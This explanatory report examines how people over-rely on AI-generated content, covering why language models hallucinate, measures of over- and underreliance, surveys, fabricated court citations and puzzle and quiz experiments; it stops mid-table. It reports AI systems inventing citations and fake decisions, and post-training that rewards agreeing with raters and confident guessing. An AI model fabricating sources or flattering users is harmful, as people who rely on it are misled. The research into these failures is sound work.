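# Overreliance on AI-generated content and the ability to judge its accuracy and source

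## What does it mean to rely too much on AI-generated content?

Overreliance on AI-generated content means accepting it when it is wrong. For example, a student might copy a chatbot's false date into an essay, or an analyst might paste its miscalculated growth rate into a report. Parasuraman and Riley had already distinguished in 1997 between the "misuse" of automation (relying on it too much) and its "disuse" (relying on it too little), as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. The kind of output has changed since then. Chatbots and image generators now produce essays, charts, photographs and bibliographies that look finished, and the person who receives them often has no answer to compare them with and can't see where they came from.

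### Why fluent text can be false

A large language model, the kind of program behind these chatbots, first learns from a huge body of text how likely one stretch of text is to follow another. Developers call this stage pretraining. In a second stage, post-training, they adjust the model to give more useful answers. To answer a question, the model typically picks a next word (strictly a "token", a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer is complete.

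Grammar, spelling and citation format follow recurring patterns, which models learn very well. Many facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be inferred from a pattern. A model whose training text included the birthday once or never may not know it, but can still produce a correctly formatted date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday, but only "if you know". Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn.

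Researchers call such output a hallucination: a fluent statement or reference that is false or has no basis in any source. (The word is a poor fit, since nothing here resembles human perception going astray, but it has stuck.)

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains no mistakes. They first use the model to classify plausible statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold and as an error if the probability is below it. They then show that the model's error rate when generating text is, roughly, at least twice its error rate in this test, so a model that is bad at telling true birthdays from false ones will also generate false ones. Birthdays are hard because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once,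 a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

This result would not apply to a model that always answered "I don't know", and post-training could in principle push models some way in that direction. Kalai and colleagues think the usual scoring discourages this. Most of the standard tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns.

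*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. That definition would seem to count "I don't know" as a failure too, so the result conflicts less with Kalai's than it sounds. The second is that post-training often rewards answers that human raters like, and raters tend to like answers that agree with them. There is also more hopeful evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, but readers can't see those signals in a confident paragraph. Wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones, so style doesn't help readers tell them apart.

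### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

An AI answer can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which makes four possible outcomes. For example, suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 questions, gets 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and accepts 72 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones.

| | AI answer is right (80) | AI answer is wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | 72: appropriate reliance | 15: overreliance |
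| **User rejects** | 8: underreliance | 5: appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, in this case 15 of 20, or 75%. Underreliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, in this case 8 of 80, or 10%. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, which this user did for 77 of the 100 answers.

The 75% is the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that the user accepted. Of the 87 answers the user accepted, 15 were wrong, or about 17%. If the chatbot had made only two errors in 100 answers, a user with the same tendency would have accepted one or two of them. Experimenters often plant errors to have enough to study. An overreliance rate from such an experiment measures how often people accept the errors they see, not how often errors occur in ordinary use.

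How often a person accepts the chatbot's answers doesn't reveal either rate. A second user might also accept 87 answers, 80 right and 7 wrong, for an overreliance of 35% and an underreliance of zero. A third might accept 87 answers, 67 right and 20 wrong, for an overreliance of 100% and an underreliance of about 16%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out the general case for yes-or-no decisions in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its advice, the final decisions can be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad, the decisions are expected to be right 58% of the time.

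Schoeffer and colleagues also mention a looser usage, in which people over-rely when they accept a larger share of advice than the share that is right. By that standard, someone who accepted 60 of the 80 right answers above and all 20 wrong ones would have relied on the chatbot the right amount, because they accepted 80% of the answers and 80% were right. That seems a good reason to compute overreliance from the wrong answers alone.

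A measure of overall accuracy can miss a rise in overreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while the other half also saw the separate verdicts it had reached from the photographs and from the technical data. The extra detail made people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. Underreliance (rejecting right advice) fell from 30.2% to 25.3%, while overreliance (accepting wrong advice) rose from 58.1% to 64.2%. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, the share of correct decisions still rose by about two percentage points, a change small enough to be chance. Accepting all the advice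 would have given participants 75% correct decisions, compared with the 62% to 67% that the different groups achieved, but it would also have raised overreliance to 100%.

Researchers measure overreliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure shows by itself whether people relied on the AI appropriately. People can also agree with the AI by coincidence, as when a student already believes a wrong date and a chatbot then gives the same one. Ten of the experiments used the traditional method, which counts this as overreliance. Another ten used a newer method in which people first answer without help, and only cases where one answer is right and the other is wrong are scored. The remaining two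 measured whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision. The newer method isolates the AI's influence better, but it requires a first answer, which few people write down before using a chatbot.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises a more basic objection, arguing against grading reliance by how the answer turned out. Someone who follows an adviser with a far better record than their own acts sensibly even when the adviser turns out to be wrong. On this view, reliance is appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person. The objection is strong for single cases, because one accepted answer, whether right or wrong, does not prove how careful the person was. It is weaker for rates over many answers, because a person who could tell good answers from bad would accept the good ones at a visibly higher rate.

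Appropriate reliance can be scored only when somebody knows the quality of each output. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the output of language models is often partly right or a matter of opinion, and that people may adopt an argument but drop the figures in it. Career advice, for example, has no set of correct answers to score against.

### Dependence is a different problem

Research on education often uses "overreliance" in a different sense. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) uses it for the habit of handing analysis and reasoning over to a machine, and raises concerns about the effects on memory, creativity and independent thought. Zhai, Wibowo and Li (2024) come closer to the strict sense in *The Effects of Over-Reliance on AI Dialogue Systems on Students' Cognitive Abilities*, defining overreliance as accepting recommendations "without question", but the harm they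 review is again the loss of mental skills. Their definition also covers a student who accepts a correct answer without thinking. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) uses the term only for students' acceptance of flawed output without verification.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that they used the labels addiction, dependence and overreliance without consistent boundaries between them. Almost all of the studies used questionnaires, which can measure how much people feel they rely on a chatbot but not whether they accepted false information.

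Ibrahim and colleagues usefully distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of substituting AI output for one's own judgement and learning. Their definition of overreliance also includes delegating a decision that one ought to make oneself. Overreliance and overdependence can occur separately. A student who has a chatbot write every essay is overdependent even if all the essays are accurate. Someone who uses a chatbot once a year and copies down a false date has overrelied on it without being overdependent.

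Dependence on AI needs its own measures. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many steps a task would have taken without AI and computes the share that the tool saved, so a ten-step job cut to six steps scores 0.4. Among 40 software developers, the average was 0.45 with a one-hour limit and 0.31 with four hours. The score does not account for whether the AI's code was correct, and some developers with fairly high scores understood their finished programs well, apparently because they had used the tool to learn. Similarity between AI suggestions and a person's text does not by itself show overreliance either. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) measured how far AI suggestions shaped people's writing, after making sure that the suggestions contained no false content. They called what they measured "adoption".

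From here on, overreliance means accepting wrong output. Handing over one's own thinking goes by the name of dependence, or of cognitive offloading.

### Trust and provenance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, whereas reliance is observable behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A clerk facing a deadline may use a machine translation without trusting it, and a colleague who trusts the same tool may still translate every contract by hand because a mistake would be serious.

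*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they would rely on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. What people said therefore leaves about four fifths of the variation in their behaviour unexplained, so a survey of trust is a weak guide to reliance. It is an even weaker guide to overreliance, because following a recommendation may be the right thing to do.

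Provenance, meaning where content comes from, has two easily confused senses. It can mean the source of a claim (the document, dataset or observation that supports it) or whether a person or an AI made the content. A columnist can write every word unaided and still quote a statistic that has no source, and an AI can draft a paragraph whose every figure comes from a census table. Checking whether a text's claims are true is therefore a separate task from finding out who or what wrote it. Links to sources let readers check the supporting material, but Welzel and Vincent warn about fabricated sources, and a correctly formatted reference may cite a source that does not exist.

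### Doubting, checking and deciding

Handling AI content well means doubting an output, checking it, and deciding what to do with it, and people can fail at any of these steps. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) showed 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong, and let them look things up elsewhere. Some participants checked regardless of the question, while others never saw a need to. Being able to check did not eliminate overreliance or underreliance. Nearly every chatbot reply to a request for information contains some claim worth checking, and checking everything is hardly practical in daily life, so people need to be selective about what they doubt.

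A check can go wrong, for instance when it leads to a second page with the same mistake. Even after a sound check, the user still has to decide whether to use the output, correct it, drop it, or keep it and tell the reader where it came from. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a model despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

Educators treat these steps as part of broader sets of abilities, including digital competence and AI literacy. Digital competence is the knowledge, skills and attitudes a person needs to use digital technology critically and responsibly, from judging a website to protecting a password. AI literacy is the part of digital competence that covers understanding roughly how AI systems work, using them, evaluating their output and acting responsibly with it. A person can understand and use AI well but evaluate its output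 poorly, for example by writing skilful prompts and believing every reply.

Ethical education teaches about responsibility, honesty, attribution and harm to others in the use of AI content. It is mainly relevant to the third step, and perhaps to whether people check at all. It does not teach them how to check, so a scrupulous student who does not know how to trace a reference may still pass on a false one in good faith.

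Knowing that AI-generated content can be wrong, being able to check it, and actually checking it are different things, and one does not guarantee the next. A student may know that language models invent references and be able to look one up in a library catalogue, yet still hand in a bibliography late at night without checking it. A quiz on how AI works would test only the student's knowledge, and a supervised exercise would test only the ability to check. To find out whether students check references in practice, someone has to examine the work they hand in.

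## How does unchecked AI content end up in finished work, and how often?

Hardly any studies have examined large amounts of finished work for unchecked AI content, so most of the evidence comes from surveys that ask people what they do. The responses suggest that unchecked use is common, but they don't show how much of the unchecked material was wrong. Court records and audits of AI answers provide some evidence about errors.

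### What students and employees say they do

In December 2025 the polling company Savanta surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) report in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. Students selected from a list everything they had "ever done" with AI when preparing such work. The most common uses were having concepts explained (61%) and articles summarised (49%). A quarter had included AI-generated text after editing it, and 12% had included AI-generated text directly, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

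The rise is probably real, though a different organisation did the 2024 polling, and more students will answer yes to a question about what they have "ever" done the longer AI has been available. The figures don't measure unchecked content, because a student could confirm every fact in a paragraph before pasting it in, or rewrite every sentence and still leave in a false date.

Two other answers relate more directly to checking. The share of students who said false results made them less likely to use AI fell from 51% to 35% in a year, which could mean the tools had improved or students had stopped worrying. Students who use AI more than traditional sources, such as textbooks and lecture notes, also have less at hand to compare an answer with. This group made up 37% of students, including 8% who said they rarely used traditional sources at all.

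*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey from the University of Melbourne and KPMG. The researchers questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked those who used AI how often they had relied on its output "without evaluating the information".

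| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees who use AI** | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| **Students who use AI** | 24% | 27% | 49% |

The researchers' headline figures, 66% of employees and 76% of students, combine the last two columns, so someone who did it once or twice counts the same as someone who does it every day. Without the "rarely" answers, the figures fall to 42% and 49%.

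About half of the employees and 52% of the students said they regularly engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying the accuracy of output before using it. The same person can also report complacent use, since someone who checks most of the time may skip it when busy. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report regular critical engagement (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). Trained employees use AI more, but the University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers found that this did not fully explain the difference.

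About two thirds of the students and 56% of the employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures don't measure overreliance, because the question covers both a false reference that reached a client and a slip that the writer caught before anybody saw it, and perhaps also correct output that the user misread.

American polls from 2026 found similar results but in less detail. In February, Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees and found that half used AI in their jobs and 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a commercial poll of over 1,000 employed US adults, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it.

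Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports on a third poll, commissioned by the software company WalkMe. In a sample of 2,037, the share of US workers who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. The fall could mean that fewer workers hide their use of AI, or that fewer admit to hiding it.

### What self-report leaves out

Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous but warn that people may still have under-reported careless use because it looks bad. Even anonymously, people can't report errors they never noticed. For example, an analyst who pasted a wrong growth rate into a report and never heard about it again will sincerely say that AI has caused no mistakes.

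"Have you ever" questions can also mislead by making rare behaviour look routine. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared reported and actual AI use among workers paid to answer researchers' questionnaires online. Of 2,500 workers surveyed, one in eight said they had ever used AI on a study. Weekly ChatGPT users also donated their chat histories, which were matched against 712,930 submissions. Of those users, 68% had used AI on at least one study, but they had used it on only 1% of the submissions. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

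Part of the gap between one in eight and 68% must come from comparing a general sample with regular ChatGPT users, so the gap doesn't show that most people lied. In the same group, 68% of people had used AI for their submissions, but this affected 1% of the work. The Melbourne figure of 66% could likewise go with a small or large share of unevaluated documents. The people receiving the work were evidently not a reliable check either, since Guntuku also found that researchers approved the assisted submissions about as often as the rest and virtually always paid for them, even where they had prohibited AI.

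### How often AI answers are wrong

Whether unchecked content does damage depends partly on how much of it is wrong. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out one of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about news and current affairs in 14 languages and assessed the replies.

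Twenty percent of the answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant. That figure came largely from poor sourcing, so it doesn't measure how often Gemini made false statements. An answer can get the facts right but credit them to the wrong article or to none.

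The BBC ran a smaller study of its own earlier in 2025, and its results improved somewhat between the two rounds, but the EBU cautions against comparing that first study with the figures for all 22 broadcasters. The companies have released newer models since October 2025, so the 20% describes the assistants of that year. Only repeating the same review with today's assistants could show how far it has fallen.

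Specialised tools also had substantial error rates. Some legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents and then writes an answer from them. Magesh and colleagues measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such products in a 2025 article, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those figures are also dated now, but they show that a tool can have access to real cases and still produce false statements about the law.

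Finding the share of documents that contain AI errors requires examining finished work. Multiplying an error rate by a rate of unchecked use does not give that share, because people ask different questions at work than the journalists asked, and they may specifically check the answers that look doubtful.

### Invented citations in court

Unchecked AI content is best documented in court filings. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, the other side has good reason to look those decisions up, and judges often put what they find in writing.

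The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research in 2023 and filed a document citing at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, mainly because the claimant's lawyers had stood by the fake decisions instead of correcting them.

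Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, has collected such decisions in that database since April 2025. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The total was 1,455 by 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 2,334 as of 23 November.

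The quarterly figures are more informative than the total, which can only go up, and they have been falling. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held 690 in mid-December 2025, so roughly 250 of those older cases must have been added later. The counts for the most recent quarters will presumably grow in the same way, although erasing the whole decline would take many late additions.

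In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, writes that he knew of only two or three cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. By his provisional count, 64% of the entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Most of the cases in Charlotin's database also involve people without a lawyer, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI, so these figures don't show that people without a lawyer are more careless than lawyers, as Lee also points out about the British figures.

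### Two false citations, step by step

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, trained its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check all AI output independently before it left the firm. On 9 April 2026 the firm nonetheless filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case with AI-generated errors, including invented citations, misquoted authorities and sources that did not exist. It later apologized to the judge (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors*).

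An AI tool had produced the false material during drafting. PYMNTS, a business news site, points out that the partner in charge, Andrew Dietderich, did not name the tool in his letter to the court. Whoever used it did not carry out the independent check that the manual required. The firm's ordinary citation check, which it applied whether or not anyone had used AI, also missed the errors. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found them. On 18 April Dietderich apologised to the judge, attached a list of dozens of corrections and said the firm was filing a corrected motion. The firm also rechecked its other filings in the case and found further clerical errors, but no further AI errors.

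Many of the corrections were to wrong page references or misdescribed rulings, not to nonexistent cases. A reader who only checked that each case existed would have missed these errors.

The second error began in the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public body that prosecutes crimes in England and Wales. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) sets out the dates from the judgment. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy, now 14, for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. Her written record of the decision cited a 2024 ruling called *R v J* three times. No such ruling exists, and a search for its reference number in a database of court decisions would have shown this. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the citation stayed in the record.

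The fictitious citation stayed in the prosecutor's record for more than five months. The boy's lawyers, who were challenging the decision in the High Court, discovered that the case did not exist after the CPS disclosed the record to them on 7 October. On 15 October the prosecutor said that the citation was an error and that she had meant a real decision from 2009. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", but held that the legal principles in her record were sound and that the mistake did not affect the outcome (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

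The court did not say where the citation came from. The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес reports in *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026) that the *Guardian* attributed it to an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have set out to use AI, and a survey question about "intentional" use, such as the one Gillespie and colleagues asked, could easily have missed her. The CPS replied that its rules forbid using AI for legal decisions and require a person to check AI output. It carried out an internal review and reminded staff to cite case law only from reliable legal sources.

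In both cases the organisation had a rule that required checking, but an opponent did the checking instead. The false citation in the CPS record came to light only because the family went to court and obtained the document. Most internal records never receive that kind of scrutiny from an opponent.

### Reports, research papers and student essays

Outside the courts, the evidence is more scattered. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that the consultancy Deloitte would refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, pointed out the errors. As in the two legal cases, the discovery depended on an outsider who knew the subject and checked.

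Researchers make the same mistakes in their own writing. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported about a hundred invented references in some fifty papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted after expert review. Wilbur also mentions a misinformation expert whose evidence in a Minnesota court case about a deepfake relied on AI-generated citations. The judge then questioned the expert's credibility entirely.

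The evidence on student essays is mainly teachers' accounts. In AlgorithmWatch's *Work-shy Students, Outsourced Thinking*, a philosophy teacher in Catalonia said they had never had to fail so many students at once for citing articles that don't exist or mixing up authors. Some had cited the teacher's own writings and attributed them to other organisations. Another student handed in an essay that still had ChatGPT's warning about possible mistakes at the bottom. AlgorithmWatch also cites almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in the UK in 2023–24, but that figure counts breaches of the rules, so it can include accurate essays and leave out false references from students who were allowed to use AI.

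### Why the counts can't give a rate

A rate needs two numbers: how many documents contain unchecked AI errors, and how many documents people produced with AI. Nobody has either.

For a false citation to enter Charlotin's database, someone has to look it up, find nothing, and tell the court, unless the judge is the one who checks. The court then has to treat the matter as more than a passing point, since Charlotin generally includes only decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. The decision also has to be public, and Charlotin has to come across it. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to obtain. Lee has warned that the British list may include only a small share of cases because many lower-court decisions are never published.

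The database may miss a small or very large share of the filings with invented cases. Its 376 cases from the third quarter of 2026 would represent about 750 filings if it captured half of them, and almost 19,000 if it captured one in fifty. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of filings prepared with AI, which courts do not record.

Trends in the count are a little easier to interpret than its level. There is fair reason to think that much of the rise in 2025 was real. eDiscovery Today argued that if people had only started looking, they should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024, and they hadn't. The count then fell in 2026 while lawyers were using AI more. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. This suggests that each AI-assisted filing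 has become less likely to contain an invented case, whether because the models improved or because lawyers began checking.

That inference covers only errors that are easy to trace. Anyone can search for the name of an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to notice that the AI has misdescribed it. Hicks also lists arguments that subtly harm the client among AI's legal mistakes, and these may leave nothing to search for. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the count will fall faster than the actual number of errors.

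GPTZero's check of the conference papers came closer to measuring a rate, because the company had the whole set. It scanned more than 4,000 accepted papers and found an invented reference in roughly one in a hundred. That is a minimum for AI errors in those papers, since the check left out wrong figures, false summaries and real references that don't support the claim. The rate also can't be applied to other kinds of work, because most office documents have no reference list to scan and no opposing lawyer reads them.

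## Do people notice when an AI answer is wrong?

People notice some wrong AI answers, but in most experiments they accept more of them than they reject. Experimenters know which answers are wrong, because they either planted the errors or graded every answer, so they can count the errors people miss. Court records and surveys only cover errors that somebody discovered, so they can't show how many were missed.

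### Puzzles with a chatbot that was often wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people at the Wharton School. Preregistered means that the researchers recorded their predictions and planned analyses beforehand.

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Participants could check an answer with a little arithmetic and no outside information, so they had a fair chance of catching a mistake.

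Some participants also had a working version of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject.

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Overreliance was therefore about 80% and underreliance about 7%.

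People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These two figures include puzzles for which people didn't open the chat, so they understate the effect of using it. If people did as well as the unaided group when they left the chat closed, they solved only about 19% of the puzzles on which they received a wrong answer. This estimate is rough because people may have opened the chat mainly for puzzles they found hard.

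The 80% overreliance rate overstates the chatbot's influence. Many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer alone, and the unaided group got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some participants who "followed" the chatbot had made the same mistake themselves. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because it shows that wrong answers kept people from finding solutions they would otherwise have found. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave describes this as the key finding.

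Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale. Those who happened to get more faulty puzzles were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they infer the lack of scrutiny from participants' answers, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

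### What the two rates imply

Participants followed about 93% of the chatbot's right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones, a difference of only 13 percentage points. At these rates, if half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, 46% of the answers people adopted would be wrong, only slightly less than the 50% if they had adopted every answer.

Signal detection theory provides a standard way to separate how well people tell right from wrong from how willing they are to say yes. It assumes that each answer leaves a person with an impression of how convincing it is, and that the person accepts any answer above some threshold. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. To calculate it, one converts each acceptance rate into a z-score, the point on a standard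 bell curve with that share of the area below it, and subtracts:

d′ = z(0.927) − z(0.798) ≈ 1.45 − 0.83 ≈ 0.6

A d′ of zero would mean that people could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all. With a d′ of 0.6, a person shown a right and a wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about two thirds of the time, compared with half by guessing.

This figure is calculated from pooled rates; Shaw and Nave do not report it. The calculation treats all participants as equally likely to catch an error, although some may have caught nearly every error and others none.

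The participants also had a low threshold for accepting answers, so they accepted most of them, right or wrong. Someone with the same d′ but no bias towards accepting would accept about 62% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones. That would halve overreliance but raise underreliance from 7% to 38%. Making people more suspicious therefore leads them to reject more right answers, unless they also get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

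### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The other two experiments tested whether time pressure, or payment combined with feedback, changes this. In the time-pressure experiment, all 485 participants had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, which served as a comparison. About half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The payment experiment had 450 participants and a similar design. About half earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

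The table shows how often people in each group followed the chatbot after consulting it, with d′ calculated in the same way.

| Group | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| **Time-pressure experiment, no limit** | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| **Time-pressure experiment, 30 seconds** | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| **Payment experiment, no payment or feedback** | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
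| **Payment experiment, payment and feedback** | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

The rates of 93% and 80% come from the first experiment. In the two later groups that worked under ordinary conditions, people distinguished less well between right and wrong AI answers. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selective people were, so the slightly negative value under the limit doesn't mean that hurried people preferred wrong answers.

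Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles. Without the chatbot, accuracy on the comparison puzzle was 46.9% with unlimited time and 32.6% with a time limit. People with the time limit who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was set to give correct answers, far more than people with unlimited time solved without it. When it was set to give wrong answers, time-limited people who used it at least twice solved 12.1%.

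Payment and feedback helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. They followed wrong answers less often and right ones slightly more often. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, people who received payment and feedback solved 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 30.7% for those who received neither.

Part of that gain probably came from people trying harder at the puzzles in general, because payment and feedback also raised accuracy without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. The paid group's 45.5% was still 19 points below its accuracy without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave only tested payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The feedback also revealed that the chatbot made mistakes, which people in everyday life may not find out for a long time, if ever.

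People who reject a wrong answer don't always find the right one. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time, the right answer 20% of the time, and a different wrong answer 7% of the time. Under the time limit, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but still got the question wrong about twice as often as they rejected it and got the question right (13.8% against 6.2%), probably in part because running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

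### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Declining is often sensible when people can't tell whether an answer is right. The paper reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Four were preregistered and one was a direct replication.

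All participants received the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered incorrectly almost every time. For example, it answered that Monica drives a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo. Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

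In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% of those who could consult the model. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with its recorded answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult the recorded answers.

The next three experiments added money for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In two of these experiments, people chose whether to see the AI's answer. In the third, the answer appeared automatically, like AI summaries in search engines.

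| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optional advice** | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **Optional advice, reminders of the stakes** | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
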